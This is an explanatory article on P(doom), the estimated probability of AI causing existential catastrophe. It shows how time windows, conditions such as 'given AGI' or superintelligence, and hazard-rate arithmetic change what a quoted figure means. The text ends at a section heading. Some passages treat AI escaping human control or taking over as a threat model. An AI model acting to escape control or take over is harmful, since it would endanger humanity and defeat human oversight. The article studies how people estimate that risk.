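# Time Horizons and Conditions in Estimates of AI Catastrophe

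## What a P(doom) figure states and what it leaves out

P(doom) is the probability that a person assigns to AI causing an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Figures from researchers, executives and commentators range from close to zero to the 99.99% that Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports for Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist. Some of that spread is real disagreement, but some arises because people use the same name for different quantities. Each estimate has a window, the period in which the catastrophe must happen to count. It may also rest on a condition, an event that the person takes as given, such as the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). People often quote a P(doom) without mentioning either.

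In 2011, an interviewer for the web forum LessWrong asked Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, how likely human extinction was "as a result of badly done AI", without specifying a time horizon or conditions. Legg replied that it depended on the definitions. He thought humanity would probably die out eventually and that technology would likely play a part, but that extinction within a year of something like human-level AI was very different from extinction within a million years. He gave a number only for the one-year case, "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and doubted that anybody had a good estimate.

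Legg's range covers only the first year after human-level AI arrives, whenever that is. The question was also limited to badly made AI, which excludes futures in which developers make it well. Legg did not mention that restriction in his reply, so he may not have kept to it. If he did, his figure for human-level AI in general would have been lower. For the longer run, he said only that extinction would "probably" occur, from any cause. An online table of well-known people's estimates now lists him at about 5–50%, without a time window or condition.

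### From a forum comment to the front page

The term seems to go back to May 2009, when a programmer named Tim Tyler used it in a comment on LessWrong. Tyler asked why people had so consistently overestimated p(doom), and suggested that prophets of doom wanted attention or a heroic part to play. His example was the astronomer Martin Rees, who had given a probability of 0.5 in his book *Our Final Century*. Tyler was writing about the end of the world in general and did not mention AI.

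For years the term stayed among the forum's readers and AI researchers. It spread in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4. In July of that year, Eisikovits (2023) wrote in *The 'existential danger' from AI isn't like an atomic bomb* that executives and safety researchers had been offering such predictions for some months. The term reached a much larger public in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned with a public warning. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, backed him, writing that AI could kill all humans and that he personally thought this ">10% within the next decade". Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, called the term "suddenly mainstream".

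Hubinger's figure covers ten years and is unconditional. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) listed it with Geoffrey Hinton's 10–20%, Elon Musk's figure of up to 20% and a 25% from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, but gave no window for those three. Amodei's 25% was for things going "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. Eight days after Hubinger's post, Shendruk's *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026) quoted him accurately but, a few lines later, restated his estimate as a greater than 10% chance of destruction by 2030, which shortens the window from ten years to about four. Hubinger had made no claim about 2030, and someone who puts the risk just above 10% by 2036 could well put it far lower by 2030.

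### Probability as a degree of belief

The "P" stands for probability, which here means a degree of belief, or how confident a person is that something will happen, on a scale from 0 (certain that it will not) to 1 (certain that it will). An insurer can estimate the yearly chance of a house fire by counting past fires, but there are no past AI catastrophes to count. *What is "p(doom)"?*, an explainer for newcomers, points out that a P(doom) of 20% does not mean that doom has happened in 20% of some set of earlier cases. It is more like a traveller saying she is 90% sure that she locked the front door.

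There is no agreed method for estimating P(doom). *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes each estimate as one person's judgement of how fast AI will develop, how well governments will handle it, and how hard it will be to achieve alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Axios reported that Hinton, who has given several figures himself, told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is offering a "gut feeling". *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that these percentages make vague intuitions and fears look like measurements, though no validated model or method supports them, and that policymakers should discount them accordingly. It does not object to forecasting in general, and one co-author advises a large forecasting project on AI.

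That is a serious objection to relying on the numbers, but nobody can examine the grounds for a claim without first knowing what the claim is. Harford borrows a point here from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting. A warning that some country "may soon" face a currency crisis sounds authoritative, but no outcome could prove it wrong, because the forecaster has neither defined a crisis nor set a deadline. Tetlock's remedy was to tie each forecast to an objective measure, set a date, and wait. Harford observes that waiting is a poor way to test forecasts of human extinction. Even so, the date matters because it makes clear what the forecaster is claiming.

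A forecast can change a lot with its time horizon. Harford reports forecasts from the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project that involves Tetlock and uses AI systems as forecasters. These forecasts put the chance of AI killing about a billion people, which is well short of extinction, at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. The extra twenty years raised the upper bound tenfold. A reader who saw one of these figures without its date could misjudge the forecast by a factor of ten, which is as large as many of the disagreements between people that make the news.

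### AGI, superintelligence and "given that"

Many statements of P(doom) refer to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly all the cognitive work humans can do, which may not exist yet. People disagree about how much "roughly all" requires. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, conceded that AGI was a "gray, fuzzy thing" and then welcomed reporters to the AGI era (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). The term began in technical papers, and its meaning has since shifted, according to Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*.

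Two people could therefore state the same percentage in the same words and mean different things if the estimate mentions AGI. For someone who accepts Brockman's suggestion, the condition "given AGI" has already been met, and a period of ten years after AGI has already begun. For someone with a stricter standard, AGI is still hypothetical, and the ten years may not begin for decades.

Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Many people expect it to follow AGI, but whether it will, and how soon, is disputed. In his 2011 interview, Legg thought it more likely that the people who understood a human-level system would scale it up than that the machine would improve itself unaided, although self-improvement would probably come afterwards. He said that this later stage could be very fast and could also be impossible. An estimate that assumes AGI therefore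 still has to allow for futures in which superintelligence never comes, while an estimate that assumes superintelligence excludes them.

To assume an event in this way is to state a conditional probability: the chance that one thing happens, given that another does. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that a friend goes skiing this winter, and that if she goes there is a one-in-fifty chance that she breaks a leg on the slopes. Given that she goes, the probability of a skiing injury is 2%. With nothing assumed it is 0.4%, because in four winters out of five she stays at home. In symbols, with the vertical bar read as "given",

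$$P(\text{injury} \mid \text{skis}) = \frac{P(\text{skis and injury})}{P(\text{skis})} = \frac{0.004}{0.2} = 0.02.$$

Both numbers are correct, but they answer different questions. Her ski instructor needs the 2%. Someone deciding in the autumn whether to expect her at work all winter needs the 0.4%, along with her other risks. A figure that assumes nothing is called an unconditional probability. For AI catastrophe, it takes into account the chance that AGI never arrives.

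Ordinary sentences can easily blur the distinction between conditional and unconditional estimates. The Spectator's *The AI apocalypse is the least of our worries* defines p(doom) as the strength of a person's belief that a superintelligence will kill all humans "in the coming decades". This estimate is unconditional, so doubt that anyone will build a superintelligence lowers the figure, as does doubt that it would kill everyone. Paul Christiano, who once ran alignment research at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026, made a conditional claim. In a passage quoted by Axios, he wrote that if "we build superintelligence without more robust alignment", he expects humanity to lose control of it permanently. His claim has two conditions, that people build superintelligence and that alignment has not improved much by then. Dropping them turns a warning about one course of action into a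 forecast of what will happen.

### One term, many quantities

*Stop talking about p(doom)* (King, 2024), a LessWrong post, lists several meanings of the term. It can mean the probability that AI kills everyone within 5 to 10 years, or within 80 to 200 years. It can also mean the probability that people die shortly after AGI arrives, given that it does arrive, or the same probability for superintelligence. King estimated that there were about ten more meanings.

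King's main point was that these quantities depend on different disputes. He names three: whether large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, are capable of AGI; whether AGI will quickly become superintelligence; and whether superintelligence will be hard to align. He doesn't say which disputes matter for which meaning of P(doom), but much of this is clear. Whether language models are capable of AGI matters a lot for a 5-to-10-year figure, because if they aren't, AGI may not arrive in time to cause a catastrophe. It matters much less for a figure covering the next two centuries, when some other technology could take their place. It doesn't matter for a figure that assumes superintelligence exists, which depends mostly on how hard alignment is.

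An invented example shows how a P(doom) figure can mislead when its time horizon and conditions are left out. Ann thinks that language models will never amount to AGI, but that a real superintelligence would be close to uncontrollable. She puts the probability of catastrophe at 1% over the next ten years and 60% given superintelligence. Ben expects superintelligence within five years and thinks alignment is fairly easy, and he puts both probabilities at 4%. Ann's estimate is lower than Ben's for the next ten years but far higher given superintelligence. If each of them gives only the first number that comes to mind, such as 1% and 4%, their deep disagreement about alignment stays hidden.

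Anyone who expects AGI to become superintelligent within days and immediately settle humanity's fate will give nearly the same P(doom) for the first few years after AGI as for all time after it. Earlier arguments about AI risk often assumed this rapid course of events. People now worry about a wider range of routes to catastrophe, some of them slow, and an estimate that covers only the first few years after AGI leaves out much of the danger from the slow ones.

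Others leave out a deadline. The podcaster Lex Fridman apparently means the chance that AI kills humanity at any time in the indefinite future, according to a footnote in *Stop talking about p(doom)*. The footnote adds that many people also apply the term to other dangers, such as nuclear war and climate change. Even when AI is the only cause considered, some people use "doom" to mean human extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control. Changing the outcome can change a figure as much as changing the time window can, so a comparison of windows and conditions has to use the same outcome throughout. Few published comparisons do this. Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* plots the estimates on a single scale from 0% to 100%, with a caution that their conditions, time horizons and definitions of doom vary.

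When the outcome in question is an existential catastrophe caused by AI, most variants of P(doom) fit in a small grid. A fixed-date window ends on a calendar date, as Hubinger's in effect does in 2036. An arrival window starts when AGI is built, or superintelligence if the estimate assumes that instead. Legg's one-year figure uses an arrival window, but its condition, "badly done AI", is narrower than any in the grid. An unlimited window, like Fridman's, has no end date. Each cell contains the claim that a person assigns a probability to, with 2100 as the example end date and ten years as the example length.

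| Window | No condition | Given AGI | Given superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. | If AGI arrives by 2100, AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. | If superintelligence arrives by 2100, AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. |
| Arrival | AGI arrives, and AI causes an existential catastrophe within the next ten years. | If AGI arrives, AI causes an existential catastrophe within the next ten years. | If superintelligence arrives, AI causes an existential catastrophe within the next ten years. |
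| Unlimited | AI causes an existential catastrophe sooner or later. | If AGI ever arrives, AI causes an existential catastrophe sooner or later. | If superintelligence ever arrives, AI causes an existential catastrophe sooner or later. |

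## Time windows: by a date, within years of AGI, or ever

A fixed-date window ends on a known day. A window that starts when advanced AI arrives, such as the ten-year one Christiano has used, has no known start or end date yet, and an unlimited window never ends.

The choice of time window determines which disagreements affect the estimate. A "by 2100" estimate combines beliefs about how dangerous advanced AI is and how soon it will come, so a forecaster may give a low figure because they think AI is not very dangerous or because they think it will come late. An estimate for the years after AGI arrives depends much less on guesses about dates, but it requires deciding what counts as AGI, which is disputed. An unlimited window avoids that problem, but a prediction of catastrophe with no deadline can never be shown wrong.

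### Fixed dates and rolling periods

A window with a fixed end date gets shorter over time. When *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord's book on threats to humanity's long-term future, came out in March 2020, "by the end of 2100" covered nearly 81 years. In October 2026 it covers a little over 74, and in 2090 it will cover about ten. "In the next hundred years" always covers a hundred years, but its end date moves from 2120 for someone speaking in 2020 to 2126 for someone speaking now. The end date of Hubinger's "within the next decade" also moves. It was 2036 when he wrote the phrase, but a reader in 2030 could easily take it to mean 2040.

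"This century" is more ambiguous still, because some people use it for the calendar century and others for the next hundred years. Ord put existential risk from all causes at one in six over the next hundred years, which from 2020 runs to 2120. The philosopher David Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* reports this figure as the risk "by 2100". If the danger were the same in every year, one in six by 2120 would be about 14% by 2100. If nearly all of it came from a single event around the middle of the century, the two figures would be nearly equal. The error matters little here, but how much it matters depends on when the danger falls, which a single percentage doesn't show.

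### Hazard rates

The hazard rate is the chance that the catastrophe happens in a given year if it has not happened before. Insurers use the same idea for human lives. The hazard rate at age 90 is the chance that someone who has reached 90 dies within the year. That chance is high, although few people die at 90 because many have died earlier.

If the hazard rate $h$ is the same every year, the chance of getting through $n$ years is $(1-h)^n$, and the chance of a catastrophe within $n$ years is

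$$1-(1-h)^n.$$

Suppose that Clara and Daniel both say, at the end of 2026, that AI has a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by the end of 2100. Both are sure that AGI will come at the end of 2035, which keeps the question of conditions out of the comparison. Clara thinks that AI will be equally dangerous in every year from now on. Her 10% over 74 years gives

$$h = 1-0.9^{1/74} \approx 0.0014,$$

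or about 0.14% a year. Daniel thinks that the danger is confined to the five years after AGI arrives, from 2036 to 2040. Before then AI is too weak to cause a catastrophe, and afterwards people will have either lost control for good or learned how to keep it.

| | By 2040 | By 2100 | Next 100 years | Next 1,000 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clara: same hazard every year | 2% | 10% | 13% | 76% | tends to 100% |
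| Daniel: five dangerous years after AGI | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Clara and Daniel give about the same estimate for "by 2100", but Daniel's figure for 2040 is five times Clara's, and Clara's figure for the next thousand years is more than seven times Daniel's. For the ten years after AGI, Clara's figure is 1.4% and Daniel's is 10%. So nobody can convert a "by 2100" figure to another date without knowing, or guessing, how the person spreads the risk over time. People who do these conversions often assume a constant hazard because it makes the arithmetic easy, but for someone like Daniel the result would be badly wrong.

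Clara and Daniel would also revise their figures differently over time. If no catastrophe happens and Clara sees no reason to change her mind, her "by 2100" figure drops to about 9% at the end of 2034 and about 7% at the end of 2050, only because less time remains. Her figure for the next hundred years stays at 13%. Daniel still says 10% in 2034, but from 2041 he says zero. If Clara still said "10% by 2100" in 2050, she would sound consistent but would have raised her hazard rate by about half, to 0.21% a year.

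### Transition risk and state risk

Clara and Daniel disagree about what kind of danger AI is. The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew the relevant distinction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A state risk comes from being in a particular situation and adds up for as long as the situation lasts. A transition risk comes from passing from one situation to another. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* notes that Bostrom called this a "step risk" and that "transition risk" is Ord's term in *The Precipice*.

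Asteroids are the standard example of a state risk, which builds up over time. *State vs. step risk*, an entry on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, notes that unless somebody deflects the asteroids, the chance of a collision by 2030 is higher than the chance of one by 2029. A transition risk begins only when a particular change begins, so it does not build up while people wait, and its size does not generally depend on how long the change takes. The entry names AI as perhaps the clearest case of a transition risk.

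AI fits that description well if the danger lies in one event, such as the first time someone switches on a system able to overpower everyone else. It fits less well if developers keep building stronger systems, each with its own chance of going wrong. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) discusses an economic model of this sort, in which technology advances through a series of experiments that each carry some risk of catastrophe. The model's inventor compared it to Russian roulette. Running the experiments sooner changes only the date of a disaster, while stopping before the dangerous ones lowers the total risk. Each experiment is a transition, but a long series of them resembles a state risk. At 1% per experiment, the total risk is about 10% after ten experiments and 63% after a hundred.

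A transition can also lead into a dangerous state. Humanity might survive the arrival of superintelligence and then live for centuries with several superintelligent systems controlled by rival governments, with some chance each year of war or of a system escaping control. Someone who expects that future shares Daniel's view of the first five years and Clara's view of the years after.

### What "ever" adds up to

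Over an unlimited window, what matters most is whether the risk lasts. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write the probability that civilization survives to time $t$ as

$$S_t = e^{-\int_0^t \delta_s\,ds},$$

where $\delta_s$ is the hazard rate at time $s$. The integral adds up the hazard from now until $t$. If that sum stays finite however far ahead one looks, humanity has some chance of lasting. If it grows without limit, a catastrophe is certain sooner or later. Clara's sum grows by the same amount every year, so her "ever" tends to 100%. Daniel's stops growing at the end of 2040, and his "ever" stays at 10%.

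Even a small hazard has this effect if it lasts. The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, put the chance of human extinction from all causes at 0.1% a year. The forum post *Extinction risk and longtermism* calculates that, at this rate, humanity has about a 90% chance of surviving a century, but a 99.3% chance of dying out within 5,000 years and less than one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000 years. It describes the hundred-year figure as plausible and the others as far too gloomy because they assume that the rate never changes.

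Even if the AI hazard lasts, the probability that AI destroys humanity can stay below 100%, because something else might do so first. If Clara put all other dangers at Stern's 0.1% a year, and both hazards lasted, AI would be the cause in about 59% of cases. Other dangers also have more time to occur when the window is "ever", and Legg has remarked that humanity will probably die out eventually.

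Many people expect the danger to fade gradually, in which case the chance of a catastrophe ever happening depends on how fast it fades. If the risk is 10% in the first century and halves each century after that, the chance is about 19%. Suppose instead that the risk in each century is 10% divided by the number of the century, so 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on. The risk still falls towards zero, but the total chance of a catastrophe reaches about 41% after 10,000 years and keeps rising towards 100%.

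A person may also be unsure whether the danger exists at all. *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes Talbot Page on such cases: "there is only one 'trial'", because the catastrophic hypothesis is either true or false, and its truth is not decided anew each year. Suppose Maya thinks there is a one-in-five chance that advanced AI is dangerous by nature, with a constant hazard of 0.93% a year, and a four-in-five chance that it is harmless. She also estimates a 10% risk by 2100. Her estimate for 2040 is about 2.5%, close to Clara's, but her estimate for "ever" levels off at 20%, the chance she gives to AI being dangerous at all.

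Anyone who puts the probability of AI ever causing a catastrophe well below 100% has assumed, perhaps without noticing, that the yearly risk will fall almost to zero, that it may already be zero, or that some other disaster may come first.

### The time of perils

The best-known argument that existential risk will fall comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan. He imagined that on many planets, life might form, become intelligent, and invent technology that can save or take lives on a vast scale. Some civilizations limit what they do with it and "safely pass through the time of perils", while others perish. Ord applies this to the present, arguing in *The Precipice* that humanity's power has outgrown its wisdom. He hopes humanity will reach "existential security", meaning that it has escaped the current risks and set up lasting protection against new ones. The time-of-perils claim is thus that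 existential risk is high now and that, if humanity gets through this period, the risk will fall to a very low level and stay there. The claim covers every source of existential risk, including AI, nuclear war and engineered pandemics.

Thorstad, who is asking how much it is worth to prevent a catastrophe, disputes the second part. If the risk stays at 20% in every century, the expected future is worth only about four centuries like the present one, far less than the billions of years people speak of. Preventing a catastrophe is worth much more if a short period of danger is followed by near-safety. On his model, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries of human life if the high risk lasts two centuries and then drops to 0.1% a century. If the high risk lasts twenty centuries, the same cut is worth less than half a century. Believing both that extinction is likely and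 that preventing it matters enormously therefore depends on the time of perils being real and short, and Thorstad finds the arguments for that inconclusive.

Thorstad's general objection starts from the pessimists' reasoning. They think that risk is high because people have invented technology of unprecedented destructive power. Future technology will probably be far more powerful, which suggests that risk will rise. Sagan and Ord reply that humanity may become wiser, but Thorstad complains that neither explains how this would happen or why it would cut the risk so far and so fast. He tests the reply using unity, one of the civilizational virtues that Ord hopes for. Some countries already contain more than 5% of the world's population, so merging all countries into a single actor would multiply the number of people that those countries' governments look after by at most twenty. He reckons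 this could make reducing the risk at most twenty times as important to their governments, a much smaller change than the pessimist needs.

In Ord's account, space settlement would not help much either. It would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but he puts all natural risks together at one in 10,000 over the next century, against one in six for all risks. A few colonists on Mars would be unlikely to hinder a superintelligence that had taken over the Earth. The EA Forum's *Time of perils* quotes Carl Shulman as thinking it quite likely that the rate of catastrophe "approaches zero within a few centuries" if civilization survives. The first reason he lists is that wealth and technology will make people immune to natural disasters, but this adds little to his case because natural disasters are a tiny part of the risk.

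Thorstad takes an argument from economics more seriously. In an early paper, Leopold Aschenbrenner reasoned that as societies grow richer, extra consumption does them less good and they have more to lose, so they spend more on safety. Risk rises at first and later falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. Thorstad objected that risk in this model comes from consumption, whereas people who worry about AI think it comes from technology. He added that safety research can be dangerous, since a method for steering asteroids away from the Earth could also steer them towards it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner have since built a model in which better technology directly raises the hazard, and risk still eventually falls if the benefit of extra consumption shrinks fast enough as people get richer. They believe this version withstands his criticism.

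The model answers his complaint about consumption, but it does less to answer his other worry, that real societies will not spend what they should. In the model, a planner who need not care much about the distant future decides how much consumption to give up for safety. Real governments would each rather let the others pay. Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow for "sufficiently extreme policy failures", so their result gives good reason to think that risk could fall, but weaker reason to think that it will.

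AI might itself end the time of perils, for instance if one well-behaved system gained lasting control and suppressed every other danger. Thorstad mentions this in a footnote but leaves it out of his argument because it raises too many questions about AI for one paper. *Extinction risk and longtermism* replies that a benign superintelligence might permanently remove the other risks, and gives a probability of five or ten per cent that this or some other development will secure humanity's long-term survival. When a commenter asked why five per cent rather than 0.5 or 50, the author answered that it was a subjective judgement. A chance of that size is enough to support the author's claim that the far future is worth caring about, but it leaves a probability of 90% or more that nothing guarantees humanity's long-term survival.

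For P(doom), however, only the hazard from AI has to fall. Someone can reject the time of perils hypothesis, expecting one dangerous technology after another as long as people keep inventing, and still agree with Daniel that the arrival of AGI is a danger people face only once. Thorstad's objections do not refute Daniel, but they do challenge his belief that 2041 will be safe, since AI systems will presumably be stronger then than in 2036.

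Even if the time-of-perils claim is true, the probability that a catastrophe ever happens may still be close to 100%. A constant risk of 0.1% per century, the level in Thorstad's example, adds up to about 63% over 100,000 years. The probability over unlimited time stays low only if the risk per century keeps falling, as Shulman predicts it will.

### AGI in 2095, catastrophe in 2105

Suppose AGI arrives in 2095 and AI causes an existential catastrophe in 2105. Whether a forecast includes this case depends on its time window.

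| Window | Closes | Includes the catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2100 | 2100 | No |
| Next 100 years, counted from October 2026 | 2126 | Yes |
| Within five years of AGI | 2100 | No |
| Within ten years of AGI | 2105 | Depends on the month |
| Ever | Never | Yes |

Someone who gave a 1% chance of catastrophe by 2100 would look right in this future, although AI destroyed humanity's prospects just over four years after the deadline. Under the conditional version, "if AGI arrives by 2100, AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100", this future counts as one in which AGI turned out safe, because AGI arrived by 2100 and the catastrophe came later. Anyone who thinks AGI may come late in the century should expect their "by 2100" figure to miss many cases like this. If Daniel moved his date for AGI to the end of 2098, his figure for 2100 would fall from 10% to about 4%, even though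 he still thought AGI was just as dangerous.

The ten-year window is also awkward because its end depends on when AGI arrives. If AGI comes in June 2095, a catastrophe in March 2105 falls inside the window and one in October 2105 falls outside. Few people could name the month AGI arrived, and many would disagree about the year.

The date of the catastrophe may be just as hard to determine. AI systems might escape human control in 2099, with no prospect of anyone regaining it, and the last people might die in 2105. If only extinction counts, the catastrophe would have happened in 2105. Under the broader definition, a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, it would have happened in 2099, which falls within "by 2100". Some forecasting questions address this by asking whether the collapse begins before the deadline.

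A long gap between AGI and superintelligence raises the same problem. One author on the Effective Altruism Forum, explaining his P(doom) in 2025, accepted that the step from AGI to superintelligence might take longer than people expect, but said this did not really affect his P(doom), only how soon after AGI he expected doom. For an unlimited window, that is reasonable. A 10% risk from superintelligence is still 10% whether it arrives one year after AGI or fifty, unless the extra years change the odds, as they might if researchers used them to solve alignment or rival states used them to arm.

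Estimates for the other windows depend on timing. Suppose that AGI arrives in 2037, superintelligence follows in 2057, and only superintelligence can cause a catastrophe. The chance of a catastrophe by 2040 is then zero, and so is the chance of one within ten years of AGI. The chance of one ever happening is still 10%. An estimate for a window that began with superintelligence would also be unaffected, because the window would start whenever superintelligence arrived.

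The forum author's final figure was a 2.76% chance that AI would doom humanity by 2040. He had applied that date to the arrival of AGI, giving a 15% chance that it would not arrive by then, but he set no separate deadline for the catastrophe. His calculation was therefore closer to the chance that AGI arrives by 2040 and doom follows at some point, which would include a catastrophe in 2057. A long gap between AGI and catastrophe ought to lower the chance of doom by 2040.

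## Conditions: given AGI, given superintelligence, or no condition

A condition such as "given AGI" limits an estimate to futures in which the stated event happens. It raises the estimate if catastrophe is more common in those futures than in the rest, and lowers it if catastrophe is less common. Most conditions in use raise the estimate because they limit it to futures with very capable AI, which is what people who worry about AI mostly worry about.

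Suppose Nadia imagines 100 equally likely futures and counts a catastrophe no matter when it happens. AGI arrives by 2070 in 50 of them, later in 30, and never in 20. Superintelligence follows in 60 of the 80 futures with AGI. In 20 of those 60, developers build it within ten years, using methods like today's. She expects AI to cause an existential catastrophe in 20 of the 100 futures, spread unevenly across these groups.

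| What Nadia takes as given | Futures that remain | Catastrophes among them | Her figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| AGI arrives at some time | 80 | 20 | 25% |
| AGI arrives by 2070 | 50 | 18 | 36% |
| Superintelligence arrives at some time | 60 | 19 | 32% |
| Superintelligence arrives within ten years, built with present methods | 20 | 12 | 60% |

All five figures correctly report Nadia's one set of beliefs. Her figure given superintelligence is lower than her figure given AGI by 2070, even though superintelligence may sound more alarming. This is because she thinks AGI that arrives after 2070 is fairly safe, with two catastrophes in 30 futures, and the condition "superintelligence at some time" includes many of those futures.

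### No condition, or AGI at some time

An unconditional estimate also covers futures in which AGI proves too difficult, governments ban it, or a nuclear war ends the research first. In September 2022, Nick Beckstead of the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund linked to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, gave AGI a 60% chance of arriving by the start of 2100. On that view, there is a 40% chance that AGI does not arrive by then, which lowers any unconditional estimate for the century.

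Assuming that AGI arrives at some time excludes only the futures in which it never does, so how much this raises an estimate of catastrophe depends on how likely those futures are. In *Forecasting thread*, Eli Lifland (2022) divided the arrival of AGI among five periods, with probabilities that added up to 100%. He therefore gave no probability to AGI never arriving, and his overall estimate of about 50% is also his estimate given AGI.

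Conditioning on AGI raises an estimate of AI catastrophe only if AI is less dangerous in futures without AGI. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) makes the usual assumption that present systems are not a major source of existential risk because they are not capable enough to transform the world. Someone who fears that a weaker system will help a small group design a pandemic would disagree. Such a pandemic could prevent AGI from being built, and someone who thinks this likely enough would give a lower estimate given AGI.

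### AGI by a stated date

The FTX Future Fund offered prizes for analysis that would change its mind about AI. One question was how likely humanity was, "Conditional on AGI being developed by 2070", to "go extinct or drastically curtail its future potential" because of "loss of control of AGI". The fund's answer was 15%, which a footnote described as Beckstead's personal probability. Published analysis that moved this figure down to 7% or up to 35% would win $500,000, and moving it below 3% or above 75% would win $1.5 million. FTX then filed for bankruptcy, and Beckstead wrote that the prizes would very probably never be paid.

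This condition excludes futures in which AGI arrives after 2070 or never arrives. Excluding the futures without AGI normally raises the estimate. Excluding late arrivals raises it for someone like Nadia but lowers it for anyone who thinks late AGI is more dangerous.

The 2070 deadline applies only to the arrival of AGI. If AGI arrives in 2069 and destroys humanity's prospects in 2110, the catastrophe counts. The fund's shorthand for the question, "P(misalignment x-risk|AGI)", omits the date. A hurried reader could mistake the 15% for the risk of catastrophe by 2070, or for the risk regardless of when AGI arrives.

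In 2023 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (2023), now called Coefficient Giving, ran a smaller contest with $225,000 in prizes, partly for people who had already started work for the Future Fund's. Using the same condition, it asked how likely people were to lose control of an AGI system and suffer an existential catastrophe as a result. The judges' own answers to this question ranged from about 5% to about 50%, so careful wording had not removed a tenfold disagreement. Some of the disagreement may come from timing. The judges' probabilities for AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10% to about 45%, and a judge who expected AGI sooner may have pictured a less prepared world.

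Both contests asked only about loss of control, which is just one way AI might cause an existential catastrophe. The Future Fund's 15% therefore excludes a second danger it listed, that people with an edge in AI could seize enormous power and do lasting damage. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, an entry in the 2023 contest, puts loss of control at about 6%, given AGI by 2070, and all AGI-related catastrophes together at about 12%.

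### Superintelligence, soon or ever

Assuming that superintelligence eventually arrives excludes futures without AGI and futures in which AI reaches roughly human ability and stops there, perhaps because governments forbid further development. For most people who worry about AI, this assumption raises the estimated probability of catastrophe. It could lower the estimate for someone who mainly fears a war fought with human-level AI, since such a war might happen before anyone could build a superintelligence.

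The best-known claim of this kind is the title of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "It" is superintelligence, and the full claim has more conditions than the title. According to a sentence Lawfare quotes from the book, everyone on Earth will die if any group builds a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" and "anything remotely like the present understanding of AI". *Book Review*, a LessWrong post about the book, adds present conditions and current techniques to the title in square brackets. When the host of the podcast Clearer Thinking asked Soares whether superhuman AI would kill everyone if people built it, Soares agreed on the same two conditions and added a third, that this happened "anytime soon".

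None of this estimates the chance that anyone will build a superintelligence. Lawfare's review describes reasons to think that companies could do so, for instance by building AI systems that automate AI research, but says the book focuses mainly on what would happen if they succeeded. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), the authors' "easy call" is about the outcome of building superhuman AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares leads, treats timing as a separate matter. In MIRI's *The Problem*, its research scientists predict "an unprecedented catastrophe" if smarter-than-human AI arrives this decade. They also say that they would be moderately surprised if such AI were still two decades away, but that belief could change without affecting their prediction.

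A reader who accepts the book's claim could have a much lower P(doom) than one who doubts it, because P(doom) also depends on whether anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. If one reader agreed with Yudkowsky and Soares about the danger but thought a treaty had a 97% chance of stopping anyone from building superintelligence until the science had improved, this route to catastrophe would add only 3 percentage points to her unconditional estimate. Another reader might think the claim overconfident and give it a 50% chance of being true, but see a 90% chance that companies will build superintelligence with present methods. The same route would add 45 points to his estimate.

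Restricting an estimate to present methods excludes all futures in which researchers find better ones first. *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, another LessWrong post, recommends that people give two figures, one for superintelligence built soon under present conditions with present techniques, and one for doom all things considered. The first mostly reflects how hard the problem is, and the second also reflects how competently humanity will handle it. A commenter objected that developers will not be using present techniques by the time they build superintelligence, so the first figure could greatly overstate the real risk, and that readers would keep quoting it as a forecast of the current course. This is a good reason not to use the first figure as a forecast, but a weaker reason not to ask for it, because comparing the two figures shows how much a person is relying on better methods.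 Few forecasters say whether their figures also assume other precautions that people have yet to take.

"Present" also changes meaning depending on when it is used, as "the next decade" does. In a book published in 2025, "current techniques" means the techniques of 2025, but someone who repeats the claim in 2030 may mean different ones.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, used a similar condition in 2022. In an exercise he called a "nearcast", he assumed that developers would build transformative AI very soon, in a world otherwise much like the present one. By transformative AI he meant AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Under these assumptions, he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover below 10% or above 90%. This was the range of estimates he found defensible for takeover in this scenario, though people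 now list 10–90% as his P(doom). The range does not account for the chance that transformative AI arrives late or never.

### What counts as AGI

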